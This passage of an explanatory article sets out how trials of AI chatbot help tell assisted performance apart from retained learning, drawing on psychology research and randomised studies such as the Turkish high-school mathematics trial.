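# Assisted performance and retained learning as outcomes of AI assistance trials

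## What are assisted performance and retained learning?

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while an AI system is available. Retained learning is what the person can do later, without the AI, because of earlier practice. Researchers testing whether a chatbot helps people can measure either outcome, and one can improve while the other gets worse.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand high-school students who worked through mathematics exercises and then sat an exam on similar problems without AI. During the exercises, some students could use a plain chat interface to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, while others had only their textbook and notes. On average, the students with GPT-4 scored 48 percent better on the exercises but 17 percent worse in the exam than the students who never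 had it.

### Two phases and a control group

A trial that can separate the two outcomes has a practice phase, in which participants work or study with or without AI, and a later test phase, in which researchers score the outcome. The gap between the phases varies. The mathematics students took their exam at the end of the same 90-minute session. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested 211 undergraduates immediately after they studied an unfamiliar topic and again about a week later. A delayed test is an unassisted test given days or weeks after practice ends.

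Researchers randomly assign participants to practice with AI or without it, and those without it form the control group. People who choose to use a chatbot may be more motivated, less skilled or in more of a hurry than those who don't, and any such difference would affect their scores. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before practice starts, so a later gap between them reflects the AI and chance, and statistical methods can estimate how much of the gap chance could plausibly explain.

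Researchers usually randomise access to AI and let participants decide whether to use it. In Contractor and Reyes's study, about 68 percent of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not therefore gives the effect of offering the tool (an "intention-to-treat" effect), which can differ from the effect on those who used it.

Retained learning is also measured against a control group that practised without AI, not against what the same people knew beforehand. Suppose, with invented figures, that two groups would both have scored 35 out of 100 before practice, and that afterwards, without AI, the control group scores 50 and the AI group 42. The AI group has learned something, but 8 points less than it would have through ordinary practice. This shortfall is a learning penalty, which means that people who practised with AI do worse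 without it than people who never had it. A penalty can appear even if nobody has forgotten anything. The word "baseline" can obscure this distinction, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out, because some writers use it for a measurement before treatment and others for a control group.

### What an uplift study is

In AI policy, such experiments are often called uplift studies. They compare people with and without AI access, often to judge whether a model makes harmful acts easier. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run such studies and discussed 16 studies in detail. Six of these concerned biology or biological risk, and seven aimed in some way to assess worst-case misuse. The rest covered software engineering, medicine and other fields, so the same method is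 used to study both dangerous uses of AI and benefits such as faster programming.

Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because the word implies an improvement, and some uplift studies find none. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers the neutral "treatment effect" and lists conflicting uses of "uplift". The UK AI Safety Institute associates the word with what bad actors could do, while OpenAI has used it for differences between one model version and the next.

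Any uplift figure also depends on what the control group could use. Some researchers give their control group basic internet search, while others give it human experts or different software. Several of the misuse studies have an internet-only control group, which may use ordinary online sources but no language model.

An uplift study measures how access to AI changes human performance on a task. This definition does not specify whether people still have the AI when they are scored, so it could cover either assisted performance or retained learning. Many capability thresholds, the levels of ability that developers set as triggers for stronger safeguards, have the same ambiguity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that several refer to increasing human capabilities without specifying whether the human has AI help.

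### Four possible scores

Let Y(p,t) be the average test score, where p is 1 if AI was available during practice, t is 1 if AI is available during the test, and each is 0 otherwise. This table shows invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the four combinations of p and t.

| | No AI at test | AI at test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in practice | Y(0,0) = 50 | Y(0,1) = 70 |
| AI in practice | Y(1,0) = 42 | Y(1,1) = 75 |

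Y(0,0) is the ordinary control group, which never touches the AI. Three comparisons with it matter most:

- The **assisted effect** is Y(1,1) − Y(0,0). It compares people who have the AI throughout with people who never have it, and here it is 25 points.
- The **retained effect** is Y(1,0) − Y(0,0). It compares the same two kinds of practice when nobody has the AI at the test. Here it is −8 points, a learning penalty.
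- The **effect of handing over the tool** to someone who practised without it is Y(0,1) − Y(0,0), here 20 points.

The assisted effect contains the retained effect. To see this, subtract Y(1,0) from the assisted effect and add it back:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)]

The first bracket is the retained effect, and the second is what the tool adds at the test for people who practised with it. With the invented scores, 25 = −8 + 33. These people knew less than the control group when they took the test, but using the tool raised their scores above the control group's.

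The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any scores, and it limits what a single comparison can establish. If Y(1,0) were 58 instead of 42 and the other scores stayed the same, the assisted effect would still be 25 points, but 8 would come from extra learning and 17 from the tool. A study that compares only Y(1,1) with Y(0,0) therefore can't distinguish a chatbot that teaches from one that gets in the way of learning. Likewise, a retained effect of −8 alone isn't enough to work out how well these people would do with the AI.

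The 33-point gain also depends on who is using the tool. The same tool added only 20 points for people who had practised without it, because it adds less for people who already know more.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), an evaluation protocol, builds on much the same separation. Researchers estimate how the earlier assignment changes delayed performance and, separately, how much having the tool at the test adds after practice. The protocol cautions that neither estimate alone establishes learning, dependence or loss of skill. This caution is sound, because a large gain from the tool at the test may mean that people have come to depend on it, or only that the tool is good enough to help even an expert who has lost no skill.

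### Why a practice score is not an assisted test

Most education trials leave the right-hand column of the table empty. They report a score with AI, but it comes from the practice phase. Everyone then takes the test without AI, so the trials measure only Y(0,0) and Y(1,0).

In the mathematics trial, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 0.137 and lowered exam scores by 0.054, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between these effects, 0.191, does not measure how much the chatbot would have raised exam scores, because nobody took the exam with it. Bastani and colleagues paired each exam problem with a similar but not identical practice problem. Conditions also differed, since the control group had books and notes during practice but no aids in the exam. That group averaged 0.284 in practice and 0.321 in the exam, so scores from the two phases are not quite comparable.

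Assisted scores also depend on when they are measured. An assisted test after practice reflects both the tool and what the person learned from practising. A practice score comes before much of that learning has happened. If it resembles any of the comparisons above, it is closest to the effect of giving the tool to someone who practised without it, though that person would have finished practising before the test.

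The problem is easier to see in essays than in mathematics problems. In a study by the economists Contractor and Reyes, undergraduates wrote an analytical essay during the learning phase, some of them with AI. Contractor and Reyes point out that the quality of those essays reflected both the AI's text and anything the students had learned, so they used essays written a week later without AI to separate the two. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), a reanalysis of the mathematics trial, similarly reports separate estimates of 0.137 for aided practice and −0.054 for the later exam instead of combining them into a single effect.

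To observe Y(1,1), researchers would have to give the AI back once practice was over and set the same test that everyone else takes.

### Where the distinction comes from

Psychologists distinguished learning from performance long before chatbots existed. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) review that work in *Learning Versus Performance*. They define learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer. Transfer means using what one has learned on a task that differs from the one practised. They define performance as temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge, measurable during practice or immediately after it.

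A 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik shows why psychologists distinguish learning from performance. Three groups of rats ran a maze every day for 17 days. One group found food at the end each time, another never did, and the third found none until day 11. Up to that day, the third group made about as many errors as the rats that never got food. Once the food appeared, its errors dropped at once to about the level of the regularly fed group. The rats had been learning the maze without showing it in their performance. Later research also found that some training conditions improve people's scores during practice but lead them to retain less afterwards.

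This older definition is stricter than the one most AI trials can meet. Soderstrom and Bjork count what people do immediately after practice as performance, so an unaided exam at the end of the same session would still measure performance. Such an exam removes the AI, as Y(1,0) requires, but it gives little information about what will last. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), which deals with people who use AI to check whether claims are true, uses a much stricter outcome. It requires unaided judgment of new claims, months later, on topics the person has not practised. A retained effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long after practice the test came and how much its tasks differed from the practised ones.

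Learners in the psychologists' experiments mostly worked alone throughout, and educational computing introduced the tool. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguished effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works in partnership with it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain when the person works without it. In *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, Salomon called what remains a cognitive residue. The distinction between assisted and retained effects derives closely from this one, although an effect *of* a technology was meant to be a broad, lasting change in someone's general abilities, which a short test on familiar problems captures only in part.

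Salomon and colleagues gave the example of a skilled abacus user. She calculates better while using the abacus, which is an effect *with* it. She may also calculate better without it because she has internalized its procedures, which is an effect *of* it. They warned against confusing the two effects or neglecting either, and thought that which mattered more would depend on the circumstances. A pencil or slide rule can help people achieve more while they use it without making them any better at remembering or calculating without it.

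They also saw that the choice of outcome implies a view of what ability is. On what they called the systemic view, ability belongs to the person and the machine together and is judged by the quality of their joint product. On the analytic view, it is judged by what the human mind contributes. They asked what would follow if diagnostic software became so good that a novice doctor did little more than handle data. The doctor would be doing well if judged by the diagnoses, but an unaided test might show that the doctor had learned very little medicine.

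### Skill in using the AI

The abacus user has also learned how to work an abacus. Similarly, people who practise with a chatbot learn what to ask, how to break up a task and when to distrust an answer. This skill may last for years, but it is not retained learning, because it is of no use without the AI.

Skill with the tool can show up in the comparison of Y(1,1) with Y(0,1), where everyone has the AI at the test and only the practice differed. In the invented table, people who had practised with AI scored 75 and people who first received it at the test scored 70, although the first group knew less when both groups worked alone. Greater skill with the tool probably explains the higher score, but the comparison does not isolate that skill, because an assisted score also depends on knowledge of the subject, and spotting a wrong answer takes both.

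One researcher who runs uplift studies and worked at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use the tools. That person could succeed with the tools without getting any better at the task unaided. Another researcher complained that people often conflate how well users do with AI today and how well they would do after a few more years of experience with it.

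A common remedy is to train participants to use the AI before they start. This narrows the gap between the groups in skill with the AI but doesn't close it, because the AI group keeps using the tool throughout the practice phase and the control group does not.

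## How can help raise performance without producing learning?

The students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did better on the exercises and worse in the exam. Psychologists have observed similar reversals with help as simple as a second reading of a text. They have proposed several mechanisms to explain them, and more than one could operate in the same trial. Most of their experiments used short texts or simple movements, so the results show how AI help could affect learning, but not how much it does.

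### Retrieval strength and storage strength

Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, distinguish a memory's retrieval strength from its storage strength. Retrieval strength is how easily someone can recall the memory at a given moment, and it depends heavily on recent exposure and on cues in the situation. Storage strength is how firmly the memory is tied to other things the person knows. A hotel guest may recall a room number without effort all week and forget it soon after leaving, because its retrieval strength was high and its storage strength low.

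In this theory, what people can do now depends only on retrieval strength. Storage strength slows forgetting and speeds relearning, so its effects appear later. Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, also assume that people never lose the storage strength they have built up. On that assumption, forgetting is a loss of access to a memory that still exists.

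Storage strength and retrieval strength grow fastest under different conditions. When something is already as easy to recall as it can be, further practice adds little or nothing to storage strength. Practice can add more after some forgetting, because the learner has to work to recall the material. By the same reasoning, a student with a full solution on the screen doesn't have to recall anything, so they can score high in practice while their storage strength hardly changes.

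Bjork and Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow progress during practice but improve later recall and transfer. Examples include spacing study sessions, varying the conditions of practice, testing oneself instead of rereading, and mixing kinds of problem instead of practising one kind at a time. Bjork and Bjork describe an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor in which participants learned formulas for the volumes of several solids. A week later, those who had practised the formulas in mixed order solved 63 percent of new problems, compared with 20 percent for those who had practised one formula at a time. Someone who works through a block of problems on the same solid never has to decide which formula applies, and neither does someone whose chatbot picks the method.

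How much people seem to have learned also depends on the type of test. In an experiment by Shea and Morgan, participants practised three movement patterns 18 times each, either in blocks or in random order. The blocked group improved faster during practice. Ten days later, it seemed to have learned almost nothing when tested in random order, but it did about as well as the other group when tested in blocks. It had learned something, but could use it only when the test resembled practice.

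### A reversal between five minutes and one week

In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) compared rereading with retrieval practice, which means trying to recall material from memory. In their first experiment, 120 undergraduates studied two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Each student read one passage twice, for seven minutes each time. They read the other once and then spent seven minutes writing down everything they could remember, without feedback. Separate groups took a final recall test after five minutes, two days or a week. This table shows how much of each passage they recalled.

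| Time of final test | Passage read twice | Passage read once, then recalled |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| After 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| After 1 week | 42% | 56% |

A second experiment, with 180 students, increased the amount of rereading and recall practice. One group read a passage during four study periods, while another read it during one period and then tried to recall it three times. The rereading group read the passage 14.2 times on average and the recall group 3.4 times. After five minutes, the rereading group recalled 83 percent of the passage and the recall group 71 percent, but after a week the figures were 40 and 61 percent.

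Fordyce (2025) points out that rereading had an advantage in this design, because people who study again see every item, whereas people who take a recall test re-encounter only what they remember. The retrieval group still did better after a week. Yang (2021), in a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies), also found a reliable advantage for quizzes in real classes.

Every final test in these experiments was unaided, yet rereading produced better recall than retrieval practice after five minutes and worse recall after a week. An AI trial that tests people straight after practice could likewise miss a learning penalty, or report a benefit that disappears within days. This applies most directly to people who use a chatbot to read explanations, since that is closer to rereading than to recall. The same experiments suggest that a chatbot that quizzes its users should help them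 remember.

### The guidance hypothesis

Research on movement skills points to a different mechanism, dependence on feedback. In a 1984 review of this research, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed what became known as the guidance hypothesis. It holds that feedback after every attempt improves performance during practice by guiding learners towards the right movement, but that they come to rely on it and do worse once it stops.

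In *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (1988), Schmidt and Shapiro tested the idea for the US Army. Soldiers can get precise feedback on a shooting range, but in battle, smoke or poor light may prevent them from seeing whether they hit anything. In one experiment, 72 undergraduates each made 140 attempts to move a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly 1,000 milliseconds. Some saw their time after every attempt, while the others saw a graph of their times after each set of 5, 10 or 15 attempts. All the groups eventually received the same information about every attempt, but at different times.

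During practice, prompt feedback was clearly better. Schmidt and Shapiro measured how far each person's average time fell from the target. This error averaged 22.3 milliseconds with feedback after every attempt and 52.1 milliseconds with a graph after every 15. The groups then took two tests without feedback. After ten minutes they did not differ significantly. After two days the order had reversed, with an error of 25.6 milliseconds for the group that had waited 15 attempts and 50.6 for the group that had never had to wait. (One sentence in the results attaches these two figures to the opposite groups, but the discussion and the abstract of the journal version, by Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989), both state that longer waits led to smaller errors.)

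Schmidt and Shapiro suspected that the people who had to wait for feedback learned to judge their own errors. During the delayed test, those who had received prompt feedback tended to drift further from the target, as if they could not tell. The group that had waited longest improved, even though nobody was telling them their times. People do not need to notice their own mistakes while someone else points out every one, so a practice score with feedback does not measure that ability.

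The evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than this experiment suggests. In another experiment in the same project, Schmidt and Shapiro gave one group feedback on all 102 attempts and another group feedback on a third of them. The group with less feedback tended to do better two days later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some earlier experiments had found a clear advantage for less frequent feedback, but the people who received it less often also got more practice, so it was unclear which had helped them.

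McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning*, combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found no significant effect of reduced feedback at any point, and no significant change between practice and the delayed test. They also judged the studies severely underpowered, meaning that most had too few participants to detect a realistic effect. A related analysis of 37 studies, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, estimated the benefit of less feedback at 0.06 standard deviations on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed ones. The hypothesis predicts a larger benefit on delayed tests, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.47).

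In some experiments on harder movements, more feedback led to better retention, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998), in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, had people practise slalom movements on a ski simulator. Those who got feedback throughout retained more than those who got none, and those who got it half the time fell in between. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learning an unfamiliar arm movement guided by sound retained it better with constant feedback than with feedback on half their attempts, both immediately and after a delay. Perhaps beginners at a complicated task cannot yet judge their own errors without feedback.

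The guidance hypothesis is therefore a plausible account of how people come to depend on help, but not an established law. It gives no strong reason to expect harm from an AI that only tells people whether their own attempt was right, especially if the task is complex and new to them.

### Cognitive offloading

Chatbots often attempt a task for the user instead of just commenting on the user's attempt. Letting them do so is a form of cognitive offloading, which means using something outside one's head to reduce the mental work a task requires, as people do when they store a phone number instead of memorizing it. Offloading can improve performance immediately, and often that is the whole purpose. But it reduces learning when the offloaded work would have taught the person something.

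People remember an answer better in the long run if they produce it themselves than if someone presents it to them, which psychologists call the generation effect. Bjork and Bjork write that people who look up an answer they could have worked out "rob" themselves of "a powerful learning opportunity". Someone who had no chance of working out the answer loses little by looking it up.

The nearest equivalent in movement research is physical guidance, in which a device or another person steers the learner's limb. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994), in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, had people practise moving to a target. Some received physical guidance, and others received only information about their result. Within each group, the help was either frequent or gradually reduced. Frequent physical guidance led to the worst retention of the four combinations,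 and frequent help of either kind led to the least accurate performance on a transfer test. This suggests that help can harm learning more when it carries out the action than when it only reports the result, although the experiment tested arm movements, not reasoning.

Offloading need not reduce the learning that a trial is meant to measure. If a statistics student lets software do the arithmetic, the student gets less practice at arithmetic but may have more time to think about which statistical test to use. The same practice could then raise the student's score on an exam about choosing tests and lower it on an exam about long division. The measured effect depends largely on whether the exam requires the step that the software took over.

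### Reduced persistence

Help can also reduce how long people are willing to keep trying. Someone who can get an answer in seconds has little reason to keep working on a problem after the first failed attempt, and so gets less practice at recovering from failure. Once the help is gone, working alone may also feel slow by comparison. The next section describes trials with AI in which Liu and colleagues found reduced persistence of this kind.

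Reduced persistence makes a negative retained effect harder to interpret. A student who skips a question gets the same zero as one who tries and fails, even though the first might have solved it with five more minutes. The average score Y(1,0) can therefore fall below Y(0,0) even if both groups know the same amount. If scores are lower because students give up, a larger reward for correct answers or a rule against skipping might close much of the gap, but neither would help much if the students never learned the method.

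### Why learners misjudge what they have learned

The evidence suggests that learners often don't notice when a kind of help isn't teaching them anything, so they keep using it. At the end of practice in their second experiment, Roediger and Karpicke asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well they would remember the passage in a week. Students who had only read the passage were the most confident group, with an average rating of 4.8, but they later remembered the least. Those who had recalled it three times gave an average rating of 4.0.

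Bjork and Bjork attribute such errors to confusing retrieval strength with storage strength. When an answer comes easily, people assume they have learned it, but the ease may come from having just seen it or from cues that will be absent later. They report an experiment by Kornell and Bjork in which people learned to recognize the styles of 12 painters from six paintings each. Mixing the painters helped most participants more than studying one painter at a time. After the test, most participants still believed that studying one painter at a time had worked better.

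Teachers are prone to similar mistakes. Yang notes that learners, instructors and policymakers all tend to underestimate how much testing helps. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, trace many poor training methods to the assumption that whatever speeds improvement during training will also produce lasting skill. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) add that people with a mistaken view of their own memory tend to manage their studying badly.

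Working with a chatbot provides many of the signals that mislead people in these experiments. The work goes quickly, the explanation is fluent and the final answer is usually right. Participants' reports of having learned a lot are therefore poor evidence of retained learning, as is their satisfaction with the tool. Learners who can choose how much help to take may also take more than is good for their learning, believing that it helps.

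### Worked examples and the assistance dilemma

Struggling alone isn't necessarily the best way to learn. Bjork and Bjork stress that many difficulties are undesirable. A difficulty is useful only if it triggers the mental processes that support learning, which it can't do for learners who lack the necessary background. A beginner who stares at an equation for 20 minutes may retrieve nothing because they haven't yet learned the relevant material.

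Novices often learn more from studying solved problems than from solving the same problems themselves, a finding known as the worked-example effect. Sweller and Cooper demonstrated it with school algebra in 1985. Some students alternated between studying a solved problem and solving a similar one, while others had to solve every problem. The students given examples spent less time practicing, then solved similar test problems faster and with fewer errors. Their advantage did not extend to problems with a different structure.

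The usual explanation is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A novice faced with 3(x + 2) = 21 has to keep track of the goal, possible moves and the results of failed attempts, which leaves little attention for noticing the general method. A solution that divides both sides by 3, then subtracts 2, removes the search and shows the method. This benefit shrinks as learners gain knowledge and can reverse. Someone who already knows how to solve the equation learns little from reading the steps and would gain more from practising them.

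A chatbot's answer can serve as a worked example, but users often receive it under different conditions. In Sweller and Cooper's experiments, students studied a solved problem and then had to solve a similar one. A person who asks a chatbot to solve an assigned problem might receive an identical solution, but can copy it without studying it and ask again for the next problem.

Koedinger and Aleven (2007) worked on computer tutors that give students step-by-step feedback on problems and hints on request. They asked how such a tutor should balance giving help against withholding it, and called this the assistance dilemma. Too much help removes the thinking that produces learning, and too little leaves students stuck or practising errors. They considered the right balance a fundamental open problem and called for research into when to help and how much.

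The dilemma also explains why AI's effect on retained learning depends on how much students learn from practicing without it. The same chatbot could appear harmful if the comparison group can do most exercises with a textbook, but helpful if that group can do almost none.

### When AI help should leave learning behind

These mechanisms predict that the retained effect, Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), will depend less on whether people had an AI than on what mental work it left to them. The effect is most likely to be negative when the AI performs a step that the test will require and that learners could have performed themselves. Learners should retain more if the help comes after they have attempted the problem, stops short of the answer, or is followed by a similar problem they must solve alone. The effect is most likely to be positive among novices who would otherwise have been stuck, provided that they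 study the help rather than just copy it.

The same tool should therefore have different effects on different people in one trial. Full solutions might benefit the weakest students and hold back the strongest, and the average effect could be near zero even though both groups were affected. The best amount of help should also decrease over a course as students learn more. A system that keeps supplying full solutions after students no longer need them could hold back the same students it helped at first.

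The size of the gain in practice performance is a poor guide to how much learners have learned. Copying an answer and carefully studying a worked example both get learners through practice more quickly, but only studying the example teaches them much. Practice scores are more informative alongside a record of what learners did, such as whether they attempted a problem before asking for help.

The mechanisms should also take effect at different times. If a penalty comes from weak storage, it should be small or absent straight after practice and grow over the following days, as it did for rereading. If it comes from reduced persistence, it should appear as soon as the AI is gone, and may fade once people get used to working alone again. If learners never practised a step because the AI always performed it, the penalty should appear at once and last until they practise it. A single test at the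 end of the session can't distinguish these patterns, but adding a second test a week or more later could narrow down the explanation.

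## What did trials find when the AI was taken away?

Three research teams randomly assigned some people a chatbot, then took it away and found that they had learned less than people without one. A fourth team found the same pattern in a study where students chose whether to use AI. In all four studies, scores rose while people had the AI. The evidence for reduced learning is strongest where the chatbot gave complete answers. None of the studies establishes that people lost an ability they already had.

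### A chatbot that answers and one that hints

The mathematics trial with Turkish high-school students, which Bastani and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, compared two chatbots with ordinary practice. It ran in autumn 2023 in about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. Its four sessions covered about 15 percent of the term's mathematics curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied, and the students practised and then took a closed-book exam. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

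The researchers called the plain chatbot GPT Base. Its prompt, the hidden instructions given to GPT-4, contained the current problem and a request to help the student solve it. The other chatbot, GPT Tutor, used the same model with a longer prompt that included the correct solution, a list of common student mistakes provided by the teachers, and instructions to give hints but never the full solution.

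Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes to GPT Base, GPT Tutor, or books and notes alone. The school places students in ordinary classes at random, so the three groups were comparable. The main sample of 839 students excluded honours classes, which the school does not fill at random. This table shows the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
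| Control group's average score | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| Effect of GPT Base | +0.137 (48%) | −0.054 (−17%) |
| Effect of GPT Tutor | +0.361 (127%) | −0.004 (−1%) |

Each percentage is a change relative to the control group's average in the same phase, not a number of marks. The 17 percent reduction is about 5 marks out of 100, or a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. The practice gains look large partly because the control group scored so low in practice, so the 14 extra marks out of 100 with GPT Base are a 48 percent gain.

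The margins of error are also wide. Based on the standard errors, the true penalty from GPT Base is probably between 3 and 30 percent, while the effect of GPT Tutor is probably between a loss of about 9 percent and a gain of about 7. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but students showed no sign of learning more from them than from a textbook, and a small penalty is still possible.

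### How the students used the chatbots

Students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" Bastani and colleagues classed a conversation as superficial if the student ever just repeated the question or asked for the answer. Only a small fraction of conversations with GPT Base avoided this, but a much larger fraction with GPT Tutor did. Students also spent 13 percent more time with GPT Tutor and sent it more messages per problem, and they sent more as they got used to it.

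Asking GPT Base for the answer often didn't work, because it was correct only 51 percent of the time when Bastani and colleagues gave it each of the 57 practice problems ten times. They used the paired practice and exam problems to check whether students had done badly in the exam because the chatbot had taught them wrong methods. Students who used GPT Base scored much lower on practice problems it tended to reason wrongly about, but they did not do clearly worse on the matching exam problems.

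The students' practice scores also fell about as much when the chatbot made arithmetic slips as when its reasoning was wrong, even though high-school students should be able to catch many arithmetic slips by reading a solution carefully. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students were copying answers and using the chatbot as a "crutch".

Copying is the most likely explanation for the lower exam scores, but the chatbot's wrong answers may have contributed. Its arithmetic errors were weakly associated with lower scores. For problems that the chatbot always got right, the estimated exam penalty was 0.035, which is smaller than the overall penalty and not statistically significant.

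GPT Tutor raised practice scores much more than GPT Base, possibly in large part because its prompt contained the correct solutions. In the same analysis, GPT Base's estimated practice gain on problems it always got right was 0.362, about the same as GPT Tutor's. A more accurate model than the GPT-4 of 2023 could raise practice scores further without teaching students anything more.

Few students noticed the problem. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had done worse in the exam or learned less. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, although they had not. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, even high-achieving students were too optimistic, while teachers tended to dismiss AI's advantages.

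Both chatbots also narrowed the gap between weak and strong students during practice, but not in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice work could have concluded that the weakest students were catching up.

### A comparison with a search engine

*Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?*, a January 2026 working paper by Li, Liu and Ye, compared chatbots with a search engine rather than with textbooks and notes, which are a weak alternative for students who usually have the internet. The randomised trial covered 583 students in 12 analytics courses at Chinese universities. Li, Liu and Ye preregistered it, recording their plans before collecting the data.

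*The Answer Machine*, a blog review of the paper, reports that students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher in practice than students with a search engine, but 4.18 points lower in a paper exam without any tools. On exam questions where students select an answer, such as multiple choice, they scored about 7.7 points lower.

Another group used the same model with an instruction of about 200 words to help students break down the problem and provide background knowledge, but not to give the final answer. These students scored 9.23 points higher in the exam than the search-engine group and 13.41 points higher than the group with standard ChatGPT. According to the review, the effects were still present at another assessment weeks later.

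The hint-giving chatbot in this trial did better than its control condition, whereas GPT Tutor only matched its own. This trial had older students, a different subject and different resources for the control group, any of which could explain the difference. Students who already knew more about the course gained more from the guided version. This fits the assistance dilemma, since a hint helps only students who know enough to act on it.

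Students with the guided version who spent longer on practice scored higher on the exam, by about 4.3 points per extra minute on each problem. There was no such association for students with standard ChatGPT. This may mean that reading finished answers for longer teaches students nothing more, but students who choose to spend longer on a problem also differ in other ways. Students rated the guided version as more useful but used standard ChatGPT 12.9 percent more often.

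These figures come second-hand from a review, so they are less certain than those from the Turkish trial. The review also gives the three researchers different first names in its text and in its citation, which is a reason to doubt its details.

### Taking the chatbot away without warning

Students in the Turkish trial took an exam in every session, so they could expect to lose the chatbot. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) removed the AI partway through a series of problems. They ran three experiments, each lasting about 13 to 15 minutes, with 1,222 people in the United States recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants.

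In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, which started with sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 and became harder. For the first 12, the AI group had a sidebar with GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, while the control group worked without AI. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get a correct reply. The instructions stated that the AI would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. The researchers then removed the AI, and both groups attempted the same three final problems without it.

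Participants could skip any problem. They received the same pay however many they solved and faced no penalty for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues therefore treated skipping as a measure of giving up. This table shows the results for the three final problems in each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
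| 1. Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment (p = 0.24).

The gap in the first experiment, 57 versus 73 percent, is the largest and the least reliable. Liu and colleagues wanted only people who could do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. This check and an attention check together removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group (25 percent) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3 percent). The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members, while the AI group kept most of theirs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge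 that this could have inflated the gap.

In the second experiment, everyone first took a pretest of three easy problems without AI, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. They excluded about 12 percent of one group and 13 percent of the other. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the pretest problems, and removed it when they removed the AI. The gap in solved problems was 6 percentage points, down from 16 in the first experiment. The researchers made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop, but 6 points is the better estimate for fractions.

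The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Participants answered one pretest question, five practice questions and three final questions. The control group's sidebar contained general test-taking tips. The 13-point gap shows that the effect isn't limited to arithmetic, but its size is uncertain because only 168 people took part. Liu and colleagues estimated it at 0.42 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.73.

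These experiments also help to interpret the Turkish trial, because they show that a penalty can appear even when the chatbot is right. GPT-5 had the correct solutions to the fraction problems, so bad answers can't explain why people later did worse.

### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. About 61 percent had mainly asked for answers, 27 percent had asked for hints or clarification, and 12 percent had not used it. Those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints and 77 percent for the control group. They skipped 13 percent of the problems, compared with 5 percent for the hint group.

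Asking for answers may not have caused the whole penalty. Participants chose how to use the AI, and Liu and colleagues caution that differences between these groups are not necessarily causal. Participants who ignored the AI solved 89 percent of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group, although both groups had practised without AI help. An unused chatbot is unlikely to have improved their skills, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with.

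The groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly, but the pretest was three easy problems, which is a crude measure of ability. The trials with two chatbots are stronger evidence that complete answers do more harm than hints, because the researchers randomly assigned which kind of help each participant got.

### Homework and exams over several years

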